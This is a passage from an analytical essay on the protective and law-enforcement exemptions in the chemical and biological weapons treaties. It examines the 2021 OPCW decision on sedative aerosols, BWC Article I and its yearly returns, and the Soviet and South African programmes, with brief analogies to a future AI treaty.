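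Article II(9)(d) of the CWC permits the use of toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The treaty defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects soon pass. But the word "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control, and the treaty does not define what else it covers. A government could therefore argue that police may use a powerful sedative on armed hostage-takers.

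The strongest reply relied on the condition that a chemical's type and quantity must fit its purpose. A substance likely to kill many of the people the police are trying to save is a poor fit for a rescue. The treaty's definition of toxic chemicals also included those that cause "temporary incapacitation", so calling something a sedative did not take it outside the treaty.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board later supported this view, reporting in 2018 that chemicals acting on the central nervous system, such as the opioid fentanyl, do not meet the treaty's definition of a riot control agent. The board found that a drug that is safe under medical supervision can have "a very low safety margin" as an aerosol. The aerosol spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and the police need it to work quickly. Nobody can adjust the dose for each of several hundred people in a theatre, as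 an anaesthetist can for a patient.

Sedative aerosols also raised a military worry, because a government that develops them for its police learns to make and deliver a chemical that would disable soldiers too. In its statement, the United States claimed that some countries were hiding offensive work behind the law-enforcement exemption. The theatre siege is weaker evidence for this than it may appear, because the government there used the exemption at home rather than to hide a military programme.

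### The 2021 decision

On 1 December 2021 the members decided, by 85 votes to 10, that aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". About half of the 193 members abstained or did not vote. Fifty-two members had sponsored the proposal (OPCW, 2021).

Russia was among the ten. Its envoy at the time, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision went against the convention and did not specify which chemicals it covered. According to TASS, he said that about 10,000 substances act this way and that farmers and drug companies use them. The point about civilian use is weak, because the decision covers only aerosols used for law enforcement. His complaint about vagueness is stronger, since a police force considering a new spray would have to judge for itself whether the decision covered it. But naming the chemicals would have brought back the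 Novichok problem, because a chemist could make a new sedative that was not on the list.

Some states had reservations but did not oppose the aim. The State of Palestine (2021) said it had abstained out of concern for the convention's procedural and substantive integrity, and that it did not object to efforts to prohibit such use. The *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic* (2021) says that France voted in favour but wanted more discussion.

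The decision covers these sedatives only as aerosols, and police may still use tear gas. It does not address the sedatives' use for other permitted purposes, so hospitals can give them to patients and a defence laboratory can study them to protect soldiers. The State Department therefore overstated what the members agreed when it claimed that the vote effectively ended the exemption. Members asked the Scientific Advisory Board to keep following the science because their understanding rested on current knowledge.

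The members interpreted the treaty instead of amending it, and even that took them until nineteen years after the siege. A single vote against an amendment to Article II would have defeated it, and ten members opposed this decision. Interpretation avoided that obstacle but allowed Russia to argue that the majority had misread the treaty.

An AI treaty that permitted "safety research" without defining it would invite a similar dispute. A company could say that almost any work to make its models more reliable was safety research. Members who later tried to narrow the term would have to outvote governments whose companies had already built research programmes around the broader meaning.

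### Tear gas in Ukraine

The CWC's limit on tear gas is clearer, since police may use riot control agents but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. Korczynski accuses Russia of routinely breaking this rule in Ukraine. OPCW specialists have made four technical visits there, and Tarabrin acknowledges that they reported finding riot control agents. Anton Balakirev's *В России усомнились в честности экспертов ОЗХО, бравших пробы на Украине* (2026) reports that Tarabrin says their report is full of inconsistencies and questions their honesty.

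Ukraine published its own investigation in November 2026. Britain endorsed its conclusion that Russian forces were using these agents in battle, and said OPCW staff had confirmed that the methods met their standards. The *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* from Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero called for the OPCW to identify independently who was responsible.

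A clear rule will not stop a government that is prepared to break it, especially when its police can lawfully stock the same gas, but it does narrow the argument to the facts. In Ukraine, the two sides disagree about whether Russian soldiers used the gas. After the Moscow siege, everyone knew who had released the sedative, but governments argued for nineteen years about whether the treaty allowed it.

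## The biological treaty: a protective purpose without numbers or inspectors

The frog toxin that five European governments believe killed Navalny falls under both the BWC and the CWC. If a Russian laboratory had claimed to keep the toxin for research on an antidote, other governments would have had only one article of the BWC to judge that claim against, and no BWC inspectors to check how much the laboratory held.

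### The wording of Article I

Article I covers any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also covers any weapon, equipment or delivery system designed to spread such agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

Only the first part of Article I mentions protection. A defence ministry may hold a small amount of an agent to test a vaccine, but the article contains no matching permission for a small bomb that would spread the agent. A ministry that builds such a bomb to study the threat, a practice specialists call threat characterisation, has to argue that it did not design it for hostile purposes.

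The ban applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it treats epibatidine the same whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory. But the treaty does not define a biological agent. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop-eating insect on Cuban farms from an aircraft. At the meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands maintained that the treaty does not cover insects, according to *The INTENT Framework*, a paper by Bijl, Cürük and Ding on how to judge a laboratory's intentions.

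The words "types" and "quantities" set separate conditions. A vaccine trial can justify keeping the organism that causes the disease, but it does not automatically justify keeping even a tiny amount of a variety altered to defeat the vaccine. The quantity must also fit the purpose, although the treaty sets no figure.

Article I requires a "justification" for the type and amount of material a laboratory holds, so a director's sincere belief in the defensive value of the work is not enough. But the article does not appoint anyone to review that justification, so each government judges its own laboratories.

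"Prophylactic" refers to preventing disease. By the usual account of the negotiations, the delegates took it to include diagnosis and treatment as well as vaccines. They took "protective" to mean equipment such as masks, clothing, air and water filters, detectors and decontamination gear, and did not intend it to let a state keep agents for deterrence or retaliation. None of this is in the treaty's text, which also lacks the CWC's requirement that protective work be "directly related" to protection.

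The word "other" in "other peaceful purposes" implies that protection must be a peaceful purpose too. An army that vaccinates its soldiers so that it can safely spread a disease is therefore outside the exemption, even if its vaccine is identical to a defensive one.

### Development without research

Article I bans the development of biological weapons but does not mention research. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper from the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that serves the treaty, also leaves research out of its summary of members' duties.

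The omission leaves scientists free to study dangerous organisms, and medicine needs that research. It also leaves a gap, because weapons programmes begin with research and the treaty does not mark where research becomes development. James Giordano of the US National Defense University makes a similar complaint in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), writing that the BWC's language can condemn harmful products while "remaining silent about the up-range activities that enable them".

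The gap is narrower than it looks for laboratory work, because a researcher who experiments on an organism has to acquire and keep it, and both acts break the treaty if the type or quantity lacks a peaceful justification. The conditions on material do much less to restrict someone who designs a toxin on a computer, at least until somebody makes the toxin.

An AI treaty that banned development but not research would have a larger gap than the biological treaty. A better training algorithm is a product of research, and once researchers have found it, it may need little further development before someone can use it.

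### Whether a small justification is enough

The words "no justification" raise a different worry. In *A Dangerous Loophole*, an article in the *International Journal of Legal Information*, Raxter (2021) points out that a state could escape the ban by claiming some justification, "however minor", for almost any stock. She starts from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the standard rules for reading treaties. Its general rule gives words their ordinary meaning, and "no justification" ordinarily means none at all.

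On the stricter reading, purpose, type and quantity must all fit. For example, the health ministry of Varnia, the invented country used earlier, runs an institute that tests a vaccine on animals. The tests use 20 millilitres of bacterial culture a year, but the institute stores 40 litres, enough for 2,000 years.

If any justification is enough, Varnia complies, because the institute tests vaccines and needs the organism. On the stricter reading, its purpose and the type of organism are acceptable, but the quantity is not. The director might reply that freezers break down, experiments need repeating and other laboratories ask for samples. These are real reasons for keeping a reserve and might justify a litre, but it is hard to see how they could justify 40.

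The grammar favours the stricter reading, since the treaty requires a justification for the types and quantities, not just for having the laboratory. The looser reading would also make the reference to quantities pointless, because one genuine experiment would justify a stock of any size. And it conflicts with the rest of the Vienna rule, which requires reading the words in good faith, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The BWC's purpose is to rid the world of biological weapons, and letting a state stockpile the agents or toxins used in them does not serve that purpose.

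Raxter also does not treat the loophole as final. She surveys how governments regulate the safety and security of biological laboratories, and argues that this practice has changed what Article I requires. Her argument relies partly on the fact that governments in regions that do little of the relevant research have not objected to the research or rules of others.

This part of her case is weaker than the textual argument. A government may tighten laboratory rules because it fears accidents, without having any view on what Article I means. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, also denies that later practice can modify a treaty, although it accepts that practice can help interpret one. Raxter sets this distinction aside because modification and interpretation both change what states must do, but a government accused of a violation would insist on the distinction.

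The members' review conferences, held roughly every five years, have also supported a broad ban. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025) notes that one of them applied the general purpose criterion to genetic engineering and to any applications of genome studies. The conferences have kept type and quantity when restating the formula, but they have not agreed on what quantity is too large.

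The stricter reading is clearly better, but it settles only flagrant cases. If Varnia's institute held 200 millilitres, a ten-year supply, honest microbiologists could disagree about whether it needed that much. The institute could also cut its stock to 20 millilitres before visitors arrived and grow the rest back after they left. Computing power is easier to limit in this respect, because chips can't be regrown from a small remaining stock.

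### Yearly returns

Members tried to make up for the lack of inspections by exchanging information. At their second review conference, in 1986, they agreed on yearly returns, known as confidence-building measures, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about each other's work. They expanded the system in 1991 and revised it in 2011. A return covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. There are six forms, on these subjects:

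- research centres and laboratories, with the national biodefence programme
- outbreaks of disease
- publication of research
- laws and regulations
- past offensive and defensive programmes
- vaccine production plants.

A government uses the biodefence form to state whether it has a biodefence programme and, if so, to describe its aims, funding and sites. The form on past programmes also covers offensive work, so it matters most for countries with a weapons history, such as Russia, which inherited the Soviet programme. Other governments can compare the two forms and ask about any institute listed under both the old weapons programme and the current defence programme.

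Both forms depend on the government's honesty. Legality under Article I depends on the type and quantity of agent, but none of the six subjects is the amount a laboratory holds, so even a full return can omit it. Varnia could name its vaccine institute, describe the animal tests and list every publication without mentioning the 40 litres.

Daniel Feakes, who heads the Implementation Support Unit, told members in August 2025 that the returns are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification, and that they were not designed for assessing compliance. His briefing is in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript.

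### Who files, and who reads the returns

Participation is rising from a low base. In 2024 the unit received 113 returns, the most so far. By 12 September 2025 it had 108 for that year, from about 57 per cent of the 189 members, and it expected to pass the record. Feakes gave these figures for the change since 2020:

| Members that had | 2020 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Filed by the 15 April deadline | 39 | 67 |
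| Filed for the first time that year | 1 | 9 |
| Never filed | 62 | 35 |

Only 63 members filed every year from 2020 to 2025. The other two-thirds filed in only some years or not at all, which makes it harder for other governments to notice when a biodefence programme suddenly grows or a site drops off the list.

A member that does not file a return faces no penalty. Review conferences and the UN General Assembly have only urged members to file. The unit sends notices and offers help. Since 2022 it had run 55 training activities for 1,888 people from 145 member states, funded largely by voluntary donations. Feakes warned that the progress could reverse if the donations stopped.

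Members that don't submit returns rarely explain why. Officials who do prepare them told the unit that they often have no legal power to demand information from other ministries, and that they lack staff or time. CBW Events suggests that some states may not bother because it is unclear what the system achieves. A missing return is therefore poor evidence of a secret programme, so a government that has one can withhold its return without raising much suspicion. If reports on alignment research were voluntary, other governments would have the same difficulty interpreting a missing report.

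The returns that members file appear to have few readers. About 65 per cent of those received by August 2025 were open only to other members, so academics and journalists who might spot an omission can't read them. The unit polled national officials at a workshop in late 2024. Of the 60 or so who answered, 29 per cent never looked at other countries' returns, 30 per cent hardly did, and only 7 per cent, or about four people, read them regularly. Feakes cautioned that the group was not fully representative, but these officials were responsible for the treaty at home, so readership elsewhere in their governments is unlikely to be higher.

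Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 people about the system for *BWC confidence building measures*. They list the same weaknesses: low participation, restricted access and little analysis. They also question whether the returns are complete and accurate. The unit does not resolve these doubts, because it reports only how many returns came in. At the August 2025 meeting, Switzerland wanted the unit to describe trends in the returns' content as well. Iran objected to any use of open sources. Without them, the unit could not compare a return with, for instance, a laboratory's published scientific papers.

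Governments also disagree about what the forms should cover. Feakes said they had hardly changed since 1991. Russia wants the vaccine form to include vaccines for animals. It also wants a new form on military biological work that a country carries out abroad, and was still pressing for it a year later, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The proposed new form serves Russia's campaign over American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, but it identifies a real omission, because a government that moved sensitive defensive work to an ally's territory could leave it out of its own return.

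The only other routine way for members to account for their conduct is the compliance report they can submit to each review conference. At the 2022 conference, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were the only Middle Eastern states to submit one.

### Rewriting the definition

In November 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published papers from a competition for young biosecurity specialists. Two of them disagree about Article I. Borkar and colleagues want the members to widen the definition, while Bijl and colleagues want them to keep it and find a better way to apply it.

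Borkar and colleagues worry about attacks that cause no disease. Some bacteria corrode steel pipes and others destroy concrete, and engineers might be able to speed them up. The paper would define a biological agent to include anything living that harms "inanimate entities" essential to society and the economy. It would also count computer code as a weapon if someone designed it to make a laboratory produce a harmful agent, or to cut off the supply of a vital biological product. For the second case, the paper cites the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which stopped the drug company Merck from making certain vaccines.

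The first change seems unnecessary. Article I applies to "microbial or other biological agents" and does not mention disease. An army could not lawfully keep a microbe bred to eat through an enemy's pipelines, because it would have no peaceful justification. Borkar and colleagues concede that the focus on disease is only implicit. Their better point is that national lists of dangerous organisms leave out microbes that damage only materials, but governments can add these microbes without amending the treaty. An amendment might even do harm, because it would suggest that the old wording had allowed such weapons.

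The change on computer code goes much further, because it would make an attack on a vaccine factory's computers a breach of the biological treaty even if nobody had made or released an organism. Members already disagree about insects and would probably disagree more about ransomware.

Neither change affects the protective exemption, but Borkar and colleagues argue that it has a serious difficulty, because the tools needed to defend against a pathogen designed with AI are the same tools that could create it. They propose tying the funding and publication of high-risk research to work on a countermeasure. This would encourage useful treatments, but it would also let every dangerous project cite a protective product as its justification, even though an attacker also wants a countermeasure to protect its own troops.

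### Scoring a laboratory's intent

Bijl and colleagues think the definition has lasted well because it depends on purpose, so that it already covers gene editing and AI-designed pathogens. The difficulty lies in proving what somebody intends. Their alternative is to score each laboratory from 1 (low risk) to 4 on four matters that an auditor can observe:

- technical risk, such as unjustified possession of dangerous agents
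- executive oversight, including safety committees and training
- negligence, meaning poor records, planning or staff vetting
- transparency, such as willingness to accept audits and peer review.

The scores can then be averaged into an overall tier. The top tier indicates strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could be grounds for a formal investigation. A high score would not be a direct accusation that a government is making weapons, so Bijl and colleagues expect it to meet less diplomatic resistance than a verdict of guilty or innocent.

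Three hypothetical laboratories show why the averaging is a weakness. The first is Varnia's overstocked vaccine institute. The second is a weapons laboratory inside a well-run defence centre, which has excellent safety procedures but refuses to explain its work. The third is a poor public hospital that handles dangerous samples badly but has no harmful intent.

| Laboratory | Technical risk | Oversight | Negligence | Transparency | Average |
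|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine institute | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weapons laboratory | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Hospital | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.25 |

On these scores the hospital looks worse than the weapons laboratory. A government that is making weapons has good reason to train its staff well and keep good records, if only to avoid an accident that would expose the programme. If auditors went by the worst score instead of the average, they would flag the weapons laboratory, but also the hospital and many other badly funded laboratories. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that combining safety with security can blur the line between accidents and violations, and that poorer countries would need help to meet the standards.

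They list other objections themselves. Governments may see audits as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and biotechnology companies may fear espionage. Members would have to agree on what counts as negligence or sufficient oversight, and the BWC lacks the auditors and procedures it would need.

One part of the scheme would help with Varnia even without the scores. Bijl and colleagues treat an unjustified storage quantity as a warning sign, and suggest that a scientific body under the treaty could advise on what amounts are justified. With an agreed benchmark for vaccine tests, even a loose one, the institute's director would have to explain the other 39 litres or so.

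Giordano proposes something similar, an annex to the BWC that members would update on a fixed schedule. It would describe suspicious activity by process and scale rather than only listing organisms. This would cover new techniques better than a list can, but members would have to agree on every update, which could take as long as listing the Novichoks did. A cheat could also learn from the published indicators which signs to avoid.

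Pressure to widen the treaty's coverage continues. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, November 2026) argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel. But the members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new definition, benchmark or annex. At their annual meeting in December 2025, they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025).

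## Soviet and South African weapons work under defensive cover

The Soviet Union and South Africa both joined the BWC in 1975 and ran weapons programmes while they were members. The Soviet programme was the largest in the world and prepared for a major war. South Africa's, called Project Coast, was small, and its poisons were better suited to murdering individuals than to use in battle. Each government also did real protective or medical work, which made the weapons work harder to recognise.

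### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme was much older than the treaty. A secret decree ordered both offensive and defensive work in 1928, and scientists often did both in the same institute, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016). Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed former weapons scientists for a long history of the programme. Russia still keeps the official papers secret, and the scientists who talked came from the civilian side, so historians know much less about the military laboratories.

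Soviet military scientists did real defensive work. They developed an anthrax vaccine for livestock, and farm animal deaths from the disease fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960. They also made a similar vaccine for people, which the army gave to 9,000 soldiers before sending them into Romania in 1944. A government with results like these could truthfully answer any question about its protective purpose while still making weapons.

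By the late 1960s the weapons programme had stagnated. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Communist Party's ruling Politburo, did the most to revive it. The state had suppressed genetics for decades, leaving Soviet biology far behind the West, and he wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. The quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists agreed that Ovchinnikov had played a decisive role, and several thought he had little interest in the weapons themselves.

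*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) dates the party's approval of a massive expansion of the program to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the BWC. A secret order created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that would apply genetic engineering to weapons. Another order, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the new institutes a believable reason to exist.

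Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, but its stocks still consisted of older agents that had not been genetically modified.

Seven or eight of the plants were meant to start production if a major war seemed likely. Together they could have made thousands of tons of agent within a year. Such a plant need not hold any agent in peacetime, so a limit on stored quantities would not restrict it. The BWC, unlike the CWC, does not limit vessel size.

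Biopreparat's junior staff and neighbours heard that the institute did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. Employees with a higher clearance learned that the institute also did secret research on defence against biological weapons. Only a few employees learned that the work had an offensive aim. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 employees had clearance to know this.

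The defensive purpose was therefore a cover story for the programme's own staff as well as for foreigners. An inspector who picked employees at random would have met mostly people who sincerely described their work as medicine or defence. Some of them must have guessed the truth. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only a child could have failed to see what the work was for. But their guesses would have given an inspector little evidence. Interviews at an AI company would have the same weakness if its managers had split a forbidden project into parts that each looked harmless.

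Staff who had suspicions about their work also had trouble finding out whether it was illegal. Pravda reported that the BWC had come into force but did not print Article I, which contains the ban. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the treaty.

It is still uncertain where the Soviet defensive programme ended and the offensive one began. In the 1960s, a network of institutes that monitored plague and other natural outbreaks led the defensive work, under the name Problem 5. By the mid-1970s, the network had taken on tasks for the weapons programme. NTI's *Russia's Major Elements of the Soviet BW Program (1973-1992)* (2011) describes the extent of Problem 5's offensive role as unclear.

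### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax was common among animals in the area. The secret police seized the doctors' records and ordered the doctors to keep silent, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*.

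The city also had a military institute that officially researched military hygiene, but Zilinskas writes that its main function was to mass-produce organisms for weapons. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American intelligence analysts soon concluded that spores had escaped into the air from the institute, and that some of the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. But leading American scientists found the Soviet account believable.

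One of them, Matthew Meselson of Harvard, took a team to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died farther along the same line. A northerly wind had blown along it shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat is unlikely to have produced this pattern.

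The leak alone did not prove that the institute made weapons, since a vaccine laboratory can also have an accident. The Soviet government could have admitted the accident and called the work defensive, and foreigners without access to the site would have struggled to refute that claim.

In January 1990, after eleven years of denial, the Soviet foreign ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down. This account comes from Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, which draws on the papers of a Central Committee official.

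### Defectors, visits and Yeltsin's admission

The British already knew a great deal by then, because Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described the whole system. The British shared his account with the Americans, but neither government made it public. Zilinskas notes that the press first named Pasechnik in 1994.

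On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions over the next fourteen months when British and American leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close the programme. The two governments did not take the matter to the UN Security Council, because they wanted to settle it privately, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev.

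Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, both denied that the programme existed. Shevardnadze's notes for a meeting in August 1990 included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg concludes from Politburo documents that Gorbachev certainly knew about the programme. But he may not have known how large it was, because his officials misled him. The day after the joint protest, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent him an account that Hoffman calls very selective.

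British and American experts visited parts of the complex in January 1991. Their hosts continued to lie about what was there, but the visitors already had Pasechnik's description, so they knew which explanations to doubt and left more suspicious than they had come. Inspectors without a defector's help might well have believed the explanations.

A second important defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Ken Alibek, left in 1992. Historians have relied on much of his account, but not all of it. Alibek later wrote of plans to put biological weapons on long-range missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had such a warhead. The weapons Leitenberg could confirm relied on aircraft that could have reached Alaska but not the rest of the mainland United States.

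Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, admitted in 1992 under American pressure that an offensive programme had run until March of that year. He ordered it closed in April. Russia's yearly BWC declaration to the United Nations then confirmed research at several sites. The Spectator (1993) reports that Russia claimed all offensive work had stopped on the day of Yeltsin's decree. In August the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that they were still "very concerned".

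More defections followed, and in September the three governments signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. In the statement, Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its test site. It also reported halving the staff of its military biological programmes and cutting research funds by 30 per cent, and promised access to military sites. The three governments agreed to study whether any of their facilities had equipment or spare capacity "inconsistent with their stated purpose". This review would have extended the treaty's test of type and quantity from agents to buildings and machines, including the standby plants.

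The agreement failed over the details. Visits were to be reciprocal, and Russian negotiators used this to demand access to American military medical laboratories overseas. They also insisted on settling definitions and rules before anyone entered a Russian military site. According to Leitenberg, they obstructed the talks between 1993 and 1996 until the talks collapsed. Foreigners gained much more access to the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, where American and European aid paid for conversion to civilian work and donors could see how their money was used.

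### The argument since 1992

The State Department accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological programme as early as its compliance report for 1984 (State Department, 2020). For some years before 2021, the department only questioned Russia's compliance, but its reports since then have stated outright that Russia has an offensive programme. Its April 2025 report discusses Russia's conduct under the BWC alongside that of China, Iran and North Korea (State Department, 2025).

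When the 2021 report came out, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, criticized its "lack of any conclusive evidence" and called it "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Her criticism is partly fair, because the intelligence behind the public versions is secret and outsiders can check little of what they contain. But Russia could do much to answer the charge by opening its three main military biological laboratories, which Leitenberg described in 2014 as still closed to foreigners.

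Leitenberg was also troubled that Vladimir Putin, in 2012, included "genetic" weapons in a list of arms that Russia should develop. Such a weapon would plainly violate the BWC, and Leitenberg noted that nobody had withdrawn or explained the remark. Still, one word in a list is weak evidence of a programme.

Under Putin, officials have also effectively withdrawn Yeltsin's admission. Zilinskas reports that they now describe the Soviet programme as strictly defensive and lawful. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute has praised him for persuading the party that the country needed "biosecurity". In 1990 the Soviet government denied having a programme, but too many people have since described it for Russia to repeat that denial. The exemption lets a government admit most of the facts about such a programme and still deny that it was illegal.

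### Project Coast

South Africa began Project Coast in 1981, while its army was fighting in Angola. Its commanders argued that South African soldiers needed protection because Angolan and Cuban troops might use chemical weapons supplied by the Soviet Union, and that nobody could design the protection without studying the weapons. The military medical service ran the project under Wouter Basson, an army doctor. Defensive research fit the service's role, and a doctor who asked for a toxin probably attracted fewer questions than an artillery officer would have.

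The scientists worked for companies that looked private but depended on secret defence money. Delta G Scientific worked on chemicals, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories worked on organisms and poisons, and Protechnik tested protective equipment. Some commercial work gave the companies a believable reason to own their equipment and employ their staff. Private companies could also buy supplies abroad more easily than an army under a UN arms embargo. A scientist at one company could know very little about the others, since Basson coordinated them all.

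The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, set up after apartheid to investigate political crimes, held hearings on the project in 1998. Former Roodeplaat scientists described putting poisons and disease organisms into food, drink and cigarettes, apparently to kill opponents of the government. They also described research on a vaccine to make women infertile, and some said their managers wanted to give it to Black women without the women's knowledge. Delta G had made tear gas in bulk. It had also made large amounts of the illegal drugs methaqualone and ecstasy, supposedly to test whether they would calm a crowd.

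Protechnik was the only company that existed mainly for protective work. It worked on suits, masks and filters, and later became part of the state arms company. But Jan Lourens, the engineer who had run it, told the commission that he had also supplied tools for poisoning people. The protective results look meagre for a project that lasted more than ten years. Witnesses from the two larger companies had little protective work to describe, although the army may have received equipment that the hearings did not cover, since the commission was investigating crimes.

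*Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) reconstructs the programme from interviews, documents and the evidence at Basson's criminal trial. Much of this is testimony from participants who had reason to blame him. The High Court acquitted Basson in April 2002, so no court has confirmed the worst allegations against him, though nobody disputes that the programme existed.

Gould and Folb's book is partly a warning about the lack of supervision. The commission similarly found the military command grossly negligent for funding work that it did not understand and had not tried to understand. The generals seem to have treated the defensive justification as a substitute for supervision. Once they had accepted that the country needed protection against chemical weapons, they let Basson decide what that protection required.

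The BWC had little to do with the project's exposure. In 1992 President F. W. de Klerk ordered an inquiry into the army's covert operations, and Basson soon lost his post. The American and British governments protested privately in 1994, after the project had officially closed. In January 1997 the police arrested Basson over an ecstasy deal and found trunks full of project documents. In his preface to Gould and Folb, Desmond Tutu, who chaired the commission, credits it and the High Court with bringing out the truth. Both could do so only because the government that had kept the project secret had lost power.

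### Signs that separate defensive from offensive work

Both programmes had visible features that a purely defensive programme would not need, although an honest government can have an explanation for almost any of them.

| Sign | Soviet Union | South Africa | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities beyond the protective need | Standby plants able to make thousands of tons a year | Tear gas and drugs in bulk, but poisons in small amounts | A reserve for epidemics or riots |
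| Staff who do not fit the stated work | Thousands in "civilian" institutes under military direction | An army doctor in control of private companies | Armies pay for ordinary medical research |
| Secrecy about the programme's existence | A higher classification than nuclear weapons | Hidden ownership and funding | Enemies could exploit gaps in the defences |
| Few publications for the size of the effort | No public account of the main projects | No public account of the main projects | Commercial or military confidentiality |
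| Work on delivery | Bombs, aircraft sprayers and an island test range | Poisoned food and tools for poisoning individuals | Realistic tests of detectors and masks |
| Little protective output | Absent, since the vaccines were real | Present, with one company of three on protection | A young programme may have no results yet |

Outsiders noticed some of this in the Soviet case. In 1986 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* that the size and scope of the Soviet effort went beyond "any reasonable standard" of what protective or peaceful purposes could justify. The agency was applying the treaty's own test from a distance, and it was right, but it underestimated the extent of the programme. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme's full size became known only through the defections of 1989 and 1992.

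Outsiders could in principle have asked who owned Project Coast's companies, who their customers were and why a contract laboratory needed the particular toxins it stocked. Few had a reason to ask, because the companies were small and people abroad worried much more about South Africa's other secret weapons programme, which built nuclear bombs.

Delivery work is the strongest sign that a defensive programme is hiding weapons work, because defenders need so little of it. Testing a detector requires a small release under controlled conditions, but not a bomb that fits on an aircraft, and a poisoned cigarette has no protective use. Spare production capacity is the next strongest sign, at least for a programme that prepares for war. Looking for it would not have exposed Project Coast, which needed only a few grams, an amount that would have passed for research samples in any laboratory.

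Secrecy is a weaker sign of weapons work than it seems, since most armies hide the gaps in their defences. What a government keeps secret matters more. It is normal to declare a biodefence laboratory and withhold some test results. But a government that hides the laboratory's existence or owner gives up the main benefit of the exemption, which is being able to do the work openly.

Good protective results prove very little about whether a programme is defensive. The Soviet Union looks better than South Africa in the last row of the table, although its programme was far more dangerous. An AI laboratory's alignment results would warrant the same caution.

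The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI considers outside monitoring very difficult without visits, even though some indicators are available, and puts much of the responsibility on the scientists inside a programme to stop it drifting towards offence. The Soviet case supports this, since Pasechnik's insider account came first and led to the visits. But relying on insiders is uncomfortable for a treaty, because Pasechnik had to leave his country to tell anyone, about fourteen years after the BWC came into force.

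### How much the exemption helped

The BWC's exemption for protective work did not cause the Soviet programme, which was more than forty years old when the Soviet Union signed the treaty. The party had also approved the programme's expansion before the treaty existed. Leaders who were willing to lie to their allies, their scientists and one another would not have abandoned the programme if the BWC had lacked the exemption.

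The Soviet and South African governments could have kept most of their cover story even if the BWC had left out the word "protective", because the treaty would still have had to allow work for medicine, farming and industry. Biopreparat presented itself mainly as a civilian enterprise that made drugs and vaccines, and the South African companies posed as commercial laboratories. Only a ban on nearly all work with dangerous organisms would have ruled out these covers, and no government would have accepted the harm to public health.

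Still, the exemption made cheating easier in at least two ways. It gave staff who could see that their work was military a patriotic explanation for it, which a story about vaccines for farm animals could not have done. It also meant that accusers had to show what the work was for. Without the exemption, evidence that a secret military laboratory was growing anthrax would have come close to proving a violation.

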